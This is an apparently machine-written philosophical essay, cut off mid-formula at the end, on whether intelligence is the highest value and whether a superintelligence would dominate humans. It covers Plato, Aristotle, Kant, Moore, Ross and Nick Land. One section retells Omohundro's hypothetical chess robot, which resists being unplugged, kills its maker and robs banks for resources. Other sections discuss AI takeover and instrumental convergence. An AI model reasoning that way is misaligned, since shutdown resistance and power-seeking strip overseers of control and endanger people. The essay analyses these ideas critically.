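# Whether intelligence is the highest value, and whether a superintelligence would override all others

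## What is being claimed about intelligence, value and dominance

Whether intelligence is the highest value is a question for ethics. It asks how much intelligence is worth beside kindness, happiness, justice or life itself. Whether a superintelligence would override everything else that people care about is a prediction about how a machine would behave. (A superintelligence is a system, so far hypothetical, that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field.)

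Some philosophers argue that because intelligence is not the highest value, a superintelligence would not override the others. Some of their opponents think that intelligence should outrank every other value. Others think that a very capable agent will seek power whatever its goals, so the true ranking of values hardly matters. Much of the dispute comes from ambiguous words. "Intelligence", "highest" and "dominate" each have at least two meanings, and an argument can look sound only because one of these words changes meaning partway through.

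### Intelligence as the ability to achieve goals

In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected definitions from psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists. They report that these definitions usually treat intelligence as a property of an agent interacting with its surroundings, relate it to success at some goal, and make it depend on how well the agent adapts when goals and surroundings change. Their own definition is that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". It is still in use, and *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) examines it among the main current candidates.

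Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, expressed the sentence mathematically. An environment μ sends an agent π an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. The agent does not know in advance which environment it faces, so it has to learn from the observations and rewards. In their simplest example, someone repeatedly tosses two coins, and the agent earns a dollar each time it correctly guesses the number of heads. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head. If they are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after some rounds and change its guess.

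Write V for the total reward that the agent can expect in a given environment. Legg and Hutter admit only environments in which this total cannot exceed 1. The agent's universal intelligence is then a weighted sum:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

E is the set of such environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count for far more than complicated ones. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to favour agents that follow Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data.

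Suppose there were only three environments, with programs of 2, 3 and 10 bits and so weights of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/1024. A specialist that earned the full reward of 1 in the 10-bit environment and 0.1 in each of the others would score about 0.04. A generalist that earned 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1 would score about 0.21. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter give a very low score to Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. They point out that if someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

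The measure depends on K, which nobody can compute exactly, and its ranking of two agents can change with the choice of idealised computer that runs the programs. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. That objection concerns the weights, but the source of the reward matters more for questions of value.

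The reward comes from the environment. Legg and Hutter considered building a goal into the agent but decided against it, because each agent would then have only one goal. A reward signal leaves the goal open. If the coin game rewarded wrong guesses, a capable agent would do very well by learning to guess zero or two. An environment that rewards relieving pain and another that rewards inflicting it would have programs of nearly the same length, so the formula would give them nearly the same weight. Υ rises as an agent gets better at earning whatever reward is on offer, and the formula has no term for whether that reward was worth earning.

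A participant in the forum exchange *Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments* complained that this definition makes intelligence always good in principle, when that ought to be an open question. The participant's example was a negotiation in which the party who is credibly less clever wins more trust. The complaint is fair, but "good" here can only mean good at getting the reward, so the definition cannot show that intelligence is morally good.

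The same exchange raises the case of a child who works through an intelligence test without caring about it. Legg and Hutter's formula measures the reward an agent earns, so an able agent with other interests gets a low score. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) keep the verbal definition and regard the formula as only a preliminary step, partly because they want to include goals about the state of the world, not just a reward signal. The verbal definition is the better guide here because it counts an agent as intelligent if the agent can find effective means across many kinds of situation, even when everything it does serves one odd end.

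Ordinary speakers mean much more by "intelligence". Muehlhauser and Helm cite studies in which laypeople associated it with being careful and socially competent, and dissociated it from dishonesty. Chinese respondents tended to add modesty and perseverance. Philosophers sometimes use the term broadly too. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom 2003) defines superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including "general wisdom". A forum post, *The Superwisdom Thesis*, goes further and treats reasoning and evaluation as one faculty, so that a mind able to find elegance in equations would also recognise moral differences. One reader replied, granting that a superintelligence would discern elegance but denying that elegance makes anything valuable.

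"Intelligence" can be defined to include wisdom or not. If it does, every superintelligence is wise by definition, and the worry then applies to a machine that plans superbly but isn't intelligent in that sense. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, therefore uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at arranging for all his operations to happen on Tuesdays, and that kind of skill is what matters for what a machine could do.

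### What would make a value the highest

Something has final value if it is valuable for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is valuable because it helps bring about something else. *A Distinction in Value* (1999) separates this distinction from the question of whether a thing's value depends only on its internal properties, and Korsgaard (2012), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, also warns against conflating the two. For example, someone could hold that intelligence is good for its own sake, but only in a being that uses it decently. Intelligence would then have final value that depends on something outside it.

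An agent's final goal is whatever it pursues for its own sake, whether or not that goal is worthwhile. One of Bostrom's examples is an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay. Most people value their own survival at least partly for its own sake. The AI might not, but it could still have an instrumental reason to survive, because it has to exist to keep counting.

"Highest" can mean that a value wins every conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls this "trumping", a term from the philosopher James Griffin. If A trumps B, even the smallest amount of A is worth more than any amount of B. Simon Knutsson cites W. D. Ross, who held in 1930 that virtue is better than any amount of pleasure. "Highest" can also mean only that a value weighs most. Intelligence might then matter more, unit for unit, than anything else, but a large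 loss of happiness could still outweigh a small gain in intelligence. Griffin's "discontinuity" lies between these two meanings. For example, once people have enough comfort, any gain in understanding might outrank any further comfort.

When people say that intelligence overrides everything, they are treating it as the highest value in the strict sense, a final value that wins whenever it conflicts with any other. If a pill made you slightly better at solving problems but ended your love for your children, this view would imply that you ought to take it. A weaker view is that intelligence only weighs more than any other value. Whether to take the pill then depends on how much you gain and lose, and most people would refuse it. One convincing case like this refutes the strict view but not the weaker one.

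Even on the weaker view, an agent with great resources could neglect every value except intelligence. Suppose a unit of intelligence counts for 3, a unit of happiness counts for 2, and each unit of resources can produce one unit of either. An agent that maximises the total will put everything into intelligence and nothing into happiness, although intelligence counts for only 50% more. If returns diminish, the agent may pursue both. For example, if x units of resources put into intelligence add 3√x to the total, and y units put into happiness add 2√y, the best split is 9 to 4. So whether the lesser values survive in practice can depend as much on how returns diminish as on how the values are ranked.

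### Four claims and a chess player

Four different claims tend to travel together in this debate.

- Intelligence is not the highest value.
- Intelligence cannot be the highest value.
- A superintelligence would not treat intelligence as the highest value.
- A superintelligence would not dominate humans, that is, would not gain control over them that they cannot reverse.

If intelligence cannot be the highest value, then it is not. No other claim on the list follows from another without help.

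A machine could be highly intelligent and value nothing except winning at chess. The example comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who opened a paper by asking whether building a chess-playing robot could do any harm (Omohundro 2008) and later worked through the case in *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro 2013). The robot's utility function, its numerical score for outcomes, rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. If someone unplugs the robot, it can't win any more games, so it has a reason to prevent this. If its maker is likely to keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to kill him, because its utility function puts no negative weight on murder. More computing power and money would help it win, so it also has a reason to break into computers and rob banks.

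Now suppose that the robot is clever enough to succeed at all this and that people permanently lose control of it. Nothing in the story makes intelligence the highest value, and the robot doesn't treat it that way either. It improves its search algorithms because better search wins games, and it would give up any part of its understanding that kept it from winning. In this story, then, a superintelligence dominates humans even though intelligence is not the highest value.

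*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018), a post on a research project's blog, objects that an ordinary chess program could never behave like this. Its goal has meaning only within the space of chess positions that its designers defined, and disabling an engineer is not a move in chess. The post adds that giving the program a wider space of actions begs the question. This is a sound criticism of any fear of Deep Blue, which has only a narrow skill. But the example needs a system with a narrow goal and very broad skill, and the post concedes that a chess system able to act beyond the board could be expected to find the tactics that Omohundro describes. Such a system only has to be possible for the example to separate the claims. The idea that many other goals would push a capable system the same way, known as instrumental convergence, needs its own evidence.

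Even if intelligence were the highest value, it would not follow that a superintelligence would dominate others. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom finds nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose top goal is to serve humanity and which has no wish to revolt.

### Outranking and prevailing

The claim that intelligence would "dominate other values" may mean that it is worth more than they are, or that intelligence, or the beings that have most of it, would in fact prevail over them. Prevailing does not imply greater worth, since weeds prevail over roses in an untended garden without being worth more.

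An argument from what is valuable to what a superintelligence would do needs a premise connecting the two. The usual premise is that a superintelligence would recognise how values really rank and act accordingly. This assumes that there is a true ranking, that enough intelligence would reveal it, and that discovering it would motivate the machine. According to the orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so intelligence does not guarantee that all three assumptions hold. Even if they do hold, a machine might correctly conclude that relieving suffering matters more than intelligence, and take control of the world to relieve it. To rule that out, one must also show that the right values count against taking control.

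*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) connects intelligence to having many values without relying on a claim about what intelligence is worth. On its account, living things have no single overriding goal, because evolution spread many partial guides to fitness through the whole organism. Large language models absorb many human values from the texts they learn from, and according to the paper, this variety helps keep intelligence adaptive. If this is correct, it supports the claim that a superintelligence would not treat intelligence as the highest value. It gives weaker support to the claim that a superintelligence would not dominate humans, since human conquerors also had many values.

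Knowing a machine's goals also does not settle what it would bring about. In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, Dung defends the orthogonality thesis against objections but notes that his argument leaves open how dangerous harmful goals would be, including whether they could lead a superintelligence to cause human extinction.

The claims also call for different evidence.

| Claim | What bears on it | What does not settle it |
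|---|---|---|
| Intelligence is not the highest value | Cases where it conflicts with another good, and reasons why one should give way | Which beings or machines come out on top |
| Intelligence cannot be the highest value | Analysis of what intelligence is and how anything comes to have final value | A single case in which something else matters more |
| A superintelligence would not treat it as highest | Theories of motivation, the way training shapes goals, tests of what AI systems pursue | Proof that treating it as highest would be a mistake |
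| A superintelligence would not dominate humans | Mathematical results on power-seeking, experiments and incidents, the record of evolution and of human behaviour | Any ranking of values taken alone |

People most easily misinterpret the evidence when it concerns evolution. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) distinguishes survival value, meaning a contribution to a species' persistence, from usefulness as a means and from moral worth. A finding that general intelligence shortens or lengthens the life of a species would not show whether intelligence is good for its own sake. It would not measure intelligence either. Legg and Hutter remark that if the number of offspring were the test, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth.

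Intelligence, as Legg and Hutter define it, improves an agent's prospects on average over many environments, so the more intelligent agent can still lose in a particular one. In their example, a stranger lays out twenty ten-dollar notes and, one at a time, asks "Yes or No?" Each "Yes" earns the player the note, so by the thirteenth an intelligent player says "Yes" without hesitation. But the stranger has secretly decided to shoot anyone who says "Yes" to the thirteenth note. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say "No" and live. Anyone who predicts that a superintelligence would prevail over humans therefore has to make some claim about the environment in which the two would meet.

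## Whether intelligence is the highest good: arguments from ethics

For more than two thousand years, philosophers have argued about what intelligence is worth. They have used the word to mean skill at reaching goals, possession of knowledge, and contemplation of what one knows. An argument that succeeds against one of these may not apply to the others.

### Plato's two incomplete lives

In Plato's *Philebus* (trans. Harold North Fowler, 1925), the character Philebus holds that pleasure is the good for every living thing, while Socrates thinks that mind and wisdom are better. Protarchus takes over Philebus's side and answers Socrates's questions.

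In Plato's *Philebus*, Socrates gets Protarchus to agree that the good is perfect and sufficient, so that whoever has it needs nothing else. They also agree that every intelligent being pursues the good and has no interest in anything that leaves it out. If either pleasure or wisdom is the good, it should therefore be enough by itself. Socrates tests this by considering a life of pleasure with no wisdom and a life of wisdom with no pleasure.

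Protarchus is sure that he would want nothing beyond a lifetime of the greatest pleasures. Socrates replies that without knowledge or true opinion, Protarchus would not know that he was enjoying himself. Without memory he would not remember past enjoyment, and without the ability to calculate he could not look forward to more. Socrates compares this to the life of an oyster, which leaves Protarchus speechless.

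In the other life, a person has wisdom, knowledge and a perfect memory of everything, but never feels any pleasure or pain. Protarchus does not believe that anyone would choose this life either. He says everyone would prefer a life that combines the two. Socrates concludes that neither pleasure nor mind is the good, because the good would need nothing added to it.

Socrates and Protarchus then mix the best life they can. They admit every kind of knowledge, including the inexact kinds that people need to build houses and find their way home, but they exclude the most intense pleasures because these disturb thought. A mixture without measure and proportion ruins its ingredients, so Plato has Socrates rank measure first, proportion and beauty second, mind and wisdom third, the sciences and arts fourth, and pure pleasures fifth.

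This is a good argument against the view that intelligence is the only thing worth having. It works less well against the claim that intelligence outweighs every other good when they conflict. Even if any gain in understanding, however small, outweighed any amount of pleasure, a wise life with pleasure would still be better than an equally wise life without it, because the pleasure would not reduce understanding. Socrates repeats the test later in the dialogue and again compares wisdom without any pleasure to wisdom with some, so neither test requires giving up wisdom for pleasure.

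Suppose one person knows everything but feels nothing, while another enjoys life and knows everything except the name of one street in Athens. Most people would choose to be the second person. If they are right, intelligence does not always outweigh other values.

However, the choice may show only what suits human beings. Vogt, a scholar of ancient philosophy, points out that the good discussed in the dialogue is explicitly the good for human beings. Socrates and Protarchus do say that neither unmixed life would suit any other living being, but they give little argument for this. When Philebus objects that Socrates' candidate has also failed, Socrates replies that this may be true of his own mind but not of the divine mind. So Plato leaves open the possibility of a mind that feels no pleasure and lacks nothing.

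### Aristotle's case for contemplation

Aristotle makes the best-known case for putting an activity of the intellect first. His argument in the tenth book of the *Nicomachean Ethics* is about happiness, by which he means living well over a whole life, not a feeling. He reasons that if happiness is activity in accordance with virtue, it should be in accordance with the highest virtue, which belongs to the best thing in us. He takes this to be the intellect, whose best activity is contemplation, or dwelling on truths that one has already grasped.

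Aufderheide, in *Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics Book X*, divides Aristotle's case for contemplation into separate arguments. Contemplation is our best activity, because the intellect is the best thing in us and has the best objects. We can keep it up longer than any other activity, and it is the most pleasant. It is also the most self-sufficient, since a wise man can think alone, while a just man needs other people to treat justly. We love it for its own sake, since it produces nothing beyond the thinking. It also belongs to leisure, whereas politics and war aim at something beyond themselves.

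Aristotle also argues that reason seems to be each person's true self. It may be a small part of us, but he says it far surpasses the rest in power and value. He thinks it would be strange to choose the life of something other than oneself, and that what is proper to each thing is best and most pleasant for it. He concludes that the life of understanding is the happiest for a human being.

Some of Aristotle's arguments for contemplation prove less than he needs. A person can whittle sticks alone all day, but that does not make whittling the best activity. If contemplation ranks first partly because it is so pleasant, then pleasure is one of the standards for ranking activities. Contemplation has final value because it is loved for its own sake, but friendship can have final value too. The argument from the true self applies only to creatures whose true self is reason. Galloping may suit horses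 without being the best thing in the world, and in the same way, this argument would not show that intelligence is the best thing in the world.

Commentators also disagree about how highly Aristotle ranks contemplation. On one reading, happiness is contemplation alone, and everything else either matters less or matters because it makes room for contemplation. *Aristotle on Eudaimonia* (J. L. Ackrill, 1974) defends another reading, on which happiness includes all the goods people want for their own sake, and contemplation is the finest of them.

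Both sides can cite the first book of the *Ethics*. In the passage Lumen Learning reprints as *The Good for Man*, Aristotle says that happiness makes life lack nothing, and that it is not one good among others, because then adding even the smallest good would improve it. Contemplation alone does not seem to meet that standard, since adding a friend would improve a life of solitary thought. This favours the inclusive reading. But a few lines later he says that if there are several virtues, the human good is activity in accordance with "the best and most complete". "The best" suggests a single virtue, while "most complete" could mean either the most final or the one that includes all the others.

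If contemplation only completes the other goods, it need not take priority when it conflicts with them. Even if it does outrank them, this does not make intelligence, in the sense of an ability to achieve goals, the highest good, because Aristotle praises contemplation for achieving nothing beyond itself. In the sixth book of the Nicomachean Ethics, he calls the ability to achieve goals cleverness, and he thinks it praiseworthy when the goal is noble and mere villainy when the goal is bad.

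### Kant's cool villain

Kant begins his moral theory in *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785), often called the *Groundwork*, by claiming that nothing is good without qualification except a good will. A person with a good will does what is right because it is right. Intelligence, wit and judgement are good in many respects, but they can become "extremely bad and mischievous" when the will that uses them is not good. Kant says the same of courage, power and wealth, and he thinks even happiness can make people presumptuous.

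So the goodness of intelligence depends on what accompanies it, while Kant thinks a good will is good whatever accompanies it. Even if bad luck kept a good will from achieving anything, he says, it would still shine "like a jewel", and he values it far above anything it could bring about to satisfy our inclinations.

An admirer of intelligence could reply that a poisoner's skill is good in itself and only its effects are bad. Kant, however, says that a villain's coolness makes him more dangerous and also "directly makes him more abominable". Suppose that one poisoner planned for months and another grabbed the wrong bottle, but both failed because their victims were out. Many people would think the planner worse, although neither did any harm. But this may be because months of planning show a firmer commitment to murder. If the two were equally committed and differed only in talent, it would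 be much less clear that the more talented one was worse.

Even if Kant is wrong on this point, his objection still defeats the strict view that intelligence outweighs any value it conflicts with. Anyone who held that view would have to welcome every increase in a torturer's skill, provided that the victims' intelligence was unharmed. Replying that the skill is good in itself and the pain is bad does not avoid this conclusion, because on the strict view no amount of pain could outweigh the skill.

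The philosopher G. E. Moore objected that people acting from conscience also do very harmful things, so a good will fails too if the test is whether something can lead to harm. Kant would answer that a good will keeps its worth whatever its effects, but someone who ranks intelligence highest can say the same about intelligence. Kant's ranking therefore rests on a judgement that good will is still precious in a well-meaning blunderer in a way that brilliance is not in a torturer. This judgement is plausible, but it does not follow from what intelligence is.

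According to Kant, only a rational being can act on the idea of a moral law, so the highest good requires some intelligence. But that does not make intelligence the highest good. Kant also thinks that the requirement is modest, and being cleverer than it demands would not make anyone's will better. He says that he needs no "far-reaching penetration" to know what to do. He only has to ask whether he could will that everyone act on the same principle. For example, someone thinking of making a false promise can see that if everyone did so, nobody would believe promises.

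### Knowledge in isolation and in company

Kant and his opponents needed a way to tell whether a thing is good in itself or only useful. In *Principia Ethica*, Moore (1903) proposed imagining that the thing exists absolutely alone and asking whether its existence would still be good. This test guards against assuming that something is good in itself because we cannot do without it. Medicine, for example, is indispensable, but a universe containing only medicine would be worthless.

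Judging things in isolation can also be misleading, because the value of a whole may differ from the sum of the values of its parts. Moore called such wholes organic unities, and one of his examples is Beethoven's Fifth Symphony. Feeling the emotion that suits the music would be worth little without any awareness of the notes or how they fit together, and so would awareness of its beautiful qualities without any feeling for them. Yet a person who has both enjoys one of the best things in life.

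Suppose the awareness alone is worth 0, the emotion alone 1, and the two together 10. Removing the awareness then loses 9, and removing the emotion loses 10. These losses add up to 19, which is more than the whole was worth, so it makes no sense to ask how much of the 10 belongs to each.

Moore concluded that the most valuable things we know are personal affection and the enjoyment of beauty. He thought that knowledge has little or no value by itself but is an essential part of the highest goods. To illustrate this, he imagined someone who spends eternity enjoying splendid scenery and admirable company, none of which is real. He thought a universe with only this person in it would be far worse than one in which the scenery and company existed, partly because the person's beliefs would be false.

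The Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross held that knowledge is good in itself but less valuable than virtue. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010), he treated the moral convictions of thoughtful people as the data of ethics. He would give up a conviction only if it conflicted with others that survived reflection better, and never just to make a theory simpler. He identified four things that are good in themselves: virtue, knowledge, pleasure and justice, by which he meant happiness in proportion to merit. He ranked virtue highest and pleasure lowest.

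In *The Right and the Good* (1930), Ross argues that knowledge is good in itself by comparing two universes. They contain equal amounts of virtue and pleasure, and the virtuous receive the same share of the pleasure, but the people in one understand the laws of nature far better. Ross thought nobody could doubt that this universe was better.

Ross's verdict may not conflict with Moore's. Moore considered knowledge alone, while Ross added it to a universe that already contained virtue and pleasure. If the value of a whole can exceed the sum of its parts, knowledge could be worth nothing alone but a great deal alongside other goods. Neither thought experiment shows that knowledge is the highest good. Ross's comparison, like Plato's, keeps the other goods fixed, so it shows that knowledge adds value but not how much virtue or pleasure would be worth giving up for it. His ranking of virtue over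 knowledge needs a separate judgement.

People who do not share these judgements will find little here to change their minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* explains that Moore held that we recognise basic truths about what is good in itself as self-evident, and that he regarded any attempt to prove them from other truths as a sign of confusion. If someone imagines a universe of pure knowledge and finds it magnificent, Moore can only ask them to check that they are imagining the right thing. They may, for example, have mistakenly included their own delight at the thought of it.

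### Whether a means can be the highest value

Another argument tries to avoid such judgements by starting from the definition of intelligence.

1. Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, so it is a means.
2. A means gets all its worth from the ends that it serves.
3. Whatever gets all its worth from something else cannot be the highest value.
4. So intelligence cannot be the highest value.

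If this argument worked, it would show that intelligence could never be the highest value. The second step is the weak one. A thing's worth as a means does come from its ends, but the thing may also be worth having for itself. In the first book of the *Ethics*, Aristotle gives intelligence and sight as examples of things that people pursue even apart from anything else. He says we may also want them for their results, but we would still count them among the things that are good in themselves. Eyesight is useful for crossing roads, for example, but people would still want to see if they never had to cross one.

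The two kinds of worth are compatible because, as Korsgaard argues, a thing can have final value that depends on something outside it. Her examples include fine china and gourmet frying pans. A cook may love a good pan for its own sake, but would not if it were useless for cooking. Shelly Kagan goes further in *Rethinking Intrinsic Value* (1998) and suggests that a thing can have final value because it has been useful. His example is the pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation, which may be valuable for its own sake because of its part in freeing slaves.

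These examples show that a means can have final value, but not that every means does. John Stuart Mill held that happiness is the only thing people desire for its own sake. To explain why they also desire things like money and virtue, he said that these had become parts of their happiness. Moore called it absurd to say that a means to happiness is also a part of it. Showing that intelligence is useful, or that it helps a species survive, therefore doesn't settle whether it has final value.

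Korsgaard's frying pan does suggest a narrower argument. If the cook values the pan for its own sake only as long as it can be used for cooking, it would make no sense to give up cooking forever to keep the pan. Likewise, if intelligence is valuable only when it serves decent ends, it cannot outrank decency, because choosing intelligence over decency would destroy the condition that made intelligence worth having. This argument is valid, but a person who thinks intelligence is the highest value will deny its premise that the value of intelligence depends on decent ends.

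Someone could coherently make intelligence their only final goal, though this may also seem circular because an ability to achieve goals presupposes goals to achieve. They would be like an athlete who trains for every event, enters none and cares only about being able to win. We might think this a waste of a life, but the athlete's goal is coherent.

### Ability, exercise and feeling

Aristotle thinks the worth of an ability lies in using it, not merely in having it. In the *Ethics* he defines the human good as an activity. He notes that a person can possess virtue while asleep, and that the crown at the Olympic Games goes to those who compete, not to the strongest people in the stadium.

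The same seems true of intelligence. If a brilliant mathematician fell into a dreamless sleep and never woke, but her brain stayed intact, she would in one sense keep her ability, since she would solve hard problems if she woke. Her family would have reason to hope for that, but if we knew she would never wake, it is hard to see what good the ability would do. Intelligence, in the sense of an ability to achieve goals, is therefore a weak candidate for the highest value, because even its admirers mostly admire what people do with it.

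People can use intelligence to reach their goals or to understand things. We may admire someone's skill in organising a count of every blade of grass in a park, but the result is so pointless that it is hard to see such skill as the highest good. Understanding is a better candidate. Aristotle, Moore and Ross all consider it important, though only Aristotle might rank it highest.

Whether understanding has any worth in a being that feels nothing depends partly on what "feels nothing" means. Plato's knower has no pleasure or pain but may still be conscious. There might be something it is like for him to see why a theorem is true, even though he doesn't enjoy it. A being with no experience at all would be much stranger, because it would hold correct information and draw correct conclusions from it without being aware of them.

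The case that an intelligent being has worth looks weak if it has no experience at all. An encyclopaedia contains a great deal of truth, but adding one to an empty universe would not make that universe much better. Unlike an encyclopaedia, the being draws inferences, and some people may think this matters. Moore would give the being almost no value, because he thought the great goods are all states of consciousness and that even beauty has negligible worth when nobody is aware of it. Ross treated knowledge as a state of mind, so his view would favour the being only if a mind could know things without ever being aware of anything.

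The conscious knower without pleasure or pain is a harder case. When we imagine his life, we tend to picture something bleak and tedious, but bleakness and tedium are feelings, and he has none, so the exercise is probably biased against him. It also tests whether we would want to live his life, but his existence could be worthwhile even if his life was not good for him. On Moore's view, his knowledge would have little or no value because no suitable emotion accompanies it. Someone who finds value in a clear grasp of the truth could reasonably disagree.

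Kant provides the best argument that moral worth does not need warm feelings. He describes a philanthropist whose own sorrow has extinguished all his sympathy, but who still helps people because it is his duty. Kant thinks the man's action has genuine moral worth only then. Ross objected that acting from love has moral value too. Even if Kant is right, the philanthropist still has feelings, since he is full of sorrow, and Kant admires his will rather than his intelligence.

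### From "is not" to "cannot be"

A counterexample to the strict view must leave no loopholes. Suppose a drug would make everyone very slightly better at solving problems but miserable for the rest of their lives. Suppose too that the misery would never slow anyone's thinking or shorten anyone's life, so there would be more intelligence in the world at every later date. The strict view implies that we should give everyone the drug, but almost everyone would judge that we should not.

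This is stronger evidence than anything in the definition of intelligence, but it still rests on a judgement. Someone who agrees with the philosopher Nick Land that reason cannot rank anything above itself will not accept it. By Ross's standard, though, to reject it they would need another conviction that stands up better to reflection than the one that we should not make everyone miserable for a trivial gain in cleverness.

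This case does not refute the weaker view that intelligence only weighs more than any other value. Rejecting that view too requires accepting a ranking such as Kant's or Ross's, and Aristotle's ethics poses a serious objection to doing so if "intelligence" means contemplation.

Moore held that a claim about what is good in itself, if it is true at all, is true in every case. The worth of pain or knowledge in itself doesn't vary from one world to another, as the effects of medicine can. So if Moore is right, and a case like the drug shows that intelligence is not the highest value, it also shows that intelligence could not have been the highest value anywhere.

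Many philosophers reject the view of value that this argument depends on. Some think that things are valuable only because someone cares about them. If they are right, intelligence would be the highest value for beings who cared about it above everything else and would still do so after full reflection, and those beings would make no mistake in taking the drug.

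## The view that intelligence should outrank human values

Most people who refuse the drug that makes everyone slightly cleverer and permanently miserable are sure that misery matters more. A defender of intelligence can question this certainty, because many people were once just as sure that slavery was natural, and argument helped to change their minds. If thinking corrects our values, a much better thinker might correct them further and reject some convictions that now seem beyond question. It would then be foolish to limit intelligence to protect values that it might show to be mistaken.

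The British philosopher Nick Land takes this idea nearly as far as it can go. In *Xenosystems*, a collection of his blog posts from the 2010s, he argues that intelligence should not be subordinate to anything outside itself. Much of the book is political and belongs to neoreaction, a movement hostile to democracy, but his arguments about intelligence can be judged separately. Jessica Taylor explains in *book review xenosystems* that Land understands intelligence as whatever reduces disorder locally and steers a system into improbable states, correcting itself as it goes. This is close to the ability to achieve goals, since reaching a goal usually means bringing about something unlikely to happen by chance.

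### Values as overgrown means

One of Land's arguments concerns where values come from. Omohundro had described drives that would help with almost any goal, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources. In a post that Pollack, in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, quotes, Land claims that these drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes". He adds that "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value." A terminal value is a final value, and hypertrophy is overgrowth. For example, animals had to eat to survive, and some of them came to enjoy food for its own sake. With its unstated steps filled in, the argument is:

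1. All real purposes come from nature.
2. Nature produces a final value only when something useful as a means grows into an end.
3. So every final value is an overgrown means.
4. Intelligence is the most useful means, because it improves all the others.
5. So intelligence has the best claim to be the highest value.

Pollack finds the second step plausible. He thinks Land may believe the first step but cannot know it, because whole civilisations have looked for purposes beyond nature and Land has not shown they were wrong. Pollack also says that if nature is all there is, he is free to choose his own goals, including loving his neighbour.

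Even if the first four steps are true, the last does not follow. Friendship may have begun as a way of getting help, but people now sit with dying friends who can never repay them. Friendship has therefore become an end in itself, and by the third step it has the same standing as intelligence. To rank ends by usefulness, Land would have to say what they are useful for. In evolution, they are useful for leaving descendants, which Land does not rank highest.

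The claim that these drives are the only real purposes also looks false. People use contraception, join monasteries and care about strangers who died centuries ago. Tracing each of these back to a drive that once helped our ancestors survive would explain how the purpose arose, but it would not show that people secretly have a different one.

### Reasoning about reason

Taylor thinks Land's best argument is in a post called "Will-to-Think", which is Land's name for the drive to keep thinking, even about one's own values. Land uses this idea to oppose David Hume's view that reason only serves our desires.

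1. Anyone who asks whether to trust thinking above everything else has to think about the question.
2. By thinking about it, they already trust thinking as their guide.
3. So if they conclude that something else deserves more trust, they undermine their own conclusion.
4. Someone who refuses to think about it can't offer any reason for refusing, and will probably lose to people who do think.
5. So nothing can consistently outrank intelligence.

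"We cannot, of course, agree to think about it without already deciding", Land writes.

This view is partly right. Taylor asks how a rabbit would like the stars to be arranged into computers. The rabbit has no preference because it can't conceive of the question, and she thinks human values are also too crude to apply to much of the universe until people have thought about them more. She concludes that values we have thought about are better than values we haven't. But she also says that the will-to-think is compatible with other values, and that admitting to wanting friends may even help someone think.

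Her version is much weaker than Land's conclusion. People can use reason to make a decision without making more reason their aim. For example, a couple may think hard about whether to have another child and decide to have one, even though years of broken sleep will make it harder for them to think clearly. They do not contradict themselves by using reason to make a choice that will dull their thinking.

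Land ends the post by saying, "Whatever we want (consistently) leads through Pythia. Thus, what we really want, is Pythia." Pythia, named after the oracle at Delphi, is his term for pure, unconstrained intelligence. But breathing is also necessary for whatever we want, and few people would say it is what they really want.

People can also work out by thinking when they should not trust their thinking. Someone who knows she judges badly when drunk may hand over her car keys before the party. Land could answer that she is still following reason, because she reasoned her way to this precaution. That is true, but it makes the will-to-think compatible with any decision people reach by thinking, including a decision never to build a superintelligence.

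In *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy*, Negarestani (2025) is deliberately impolite to Land, arguing that politeness towards a position that "immunizes itself against reasons" is a form of complicity. Land's argument is open to this charge because any thoughtful objection counts as a concession under it. Negarestani is not defending ordinary human nature against machines. Triple Ampersand's *Skeletal Frameworks Against Abject Rot* (2020) compares the two programmes and finds in Negarestani's a possible route to inorganic forms of life, whereas it finds that Land's idea of the inhuman still depends on a despotic image of the human.

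### Gandhi and the pill

In a well-known thought experiment, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he can foresee that people would die if he took it. The example suggests that an agent will usually try to keep its present goals. Land thinks the example makes the question too easy, so he changes the pill. His version would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent, but it might also change what Gandhi wants, perhaps radically, and Gandhi could not predict the changes without taking it.

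Land thinks the choice depends on whether there is "anything we trust above intelligence". If there isn't, Gandhi should take the pill. If he refuses, he is protecting his present values from a mind that would understand them far better than he does, which Land calls self-destructively contradictory. Taylor says she would take the pill.

Gandhi could accept that intelligence is a good guide and still refuse. Suppose he expects to prevent 100 deaths if he stays as he is. If he takes the pill and remains committed to non-violence, he expects to prevent 1,000. If he takes it and loses that commitment, he expects to cause 5,000. Let p be the chance that his commitment survives. Judged by the lives at stake, he should take the pill only if

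$$1000p - 5000(1-p) > 100$$

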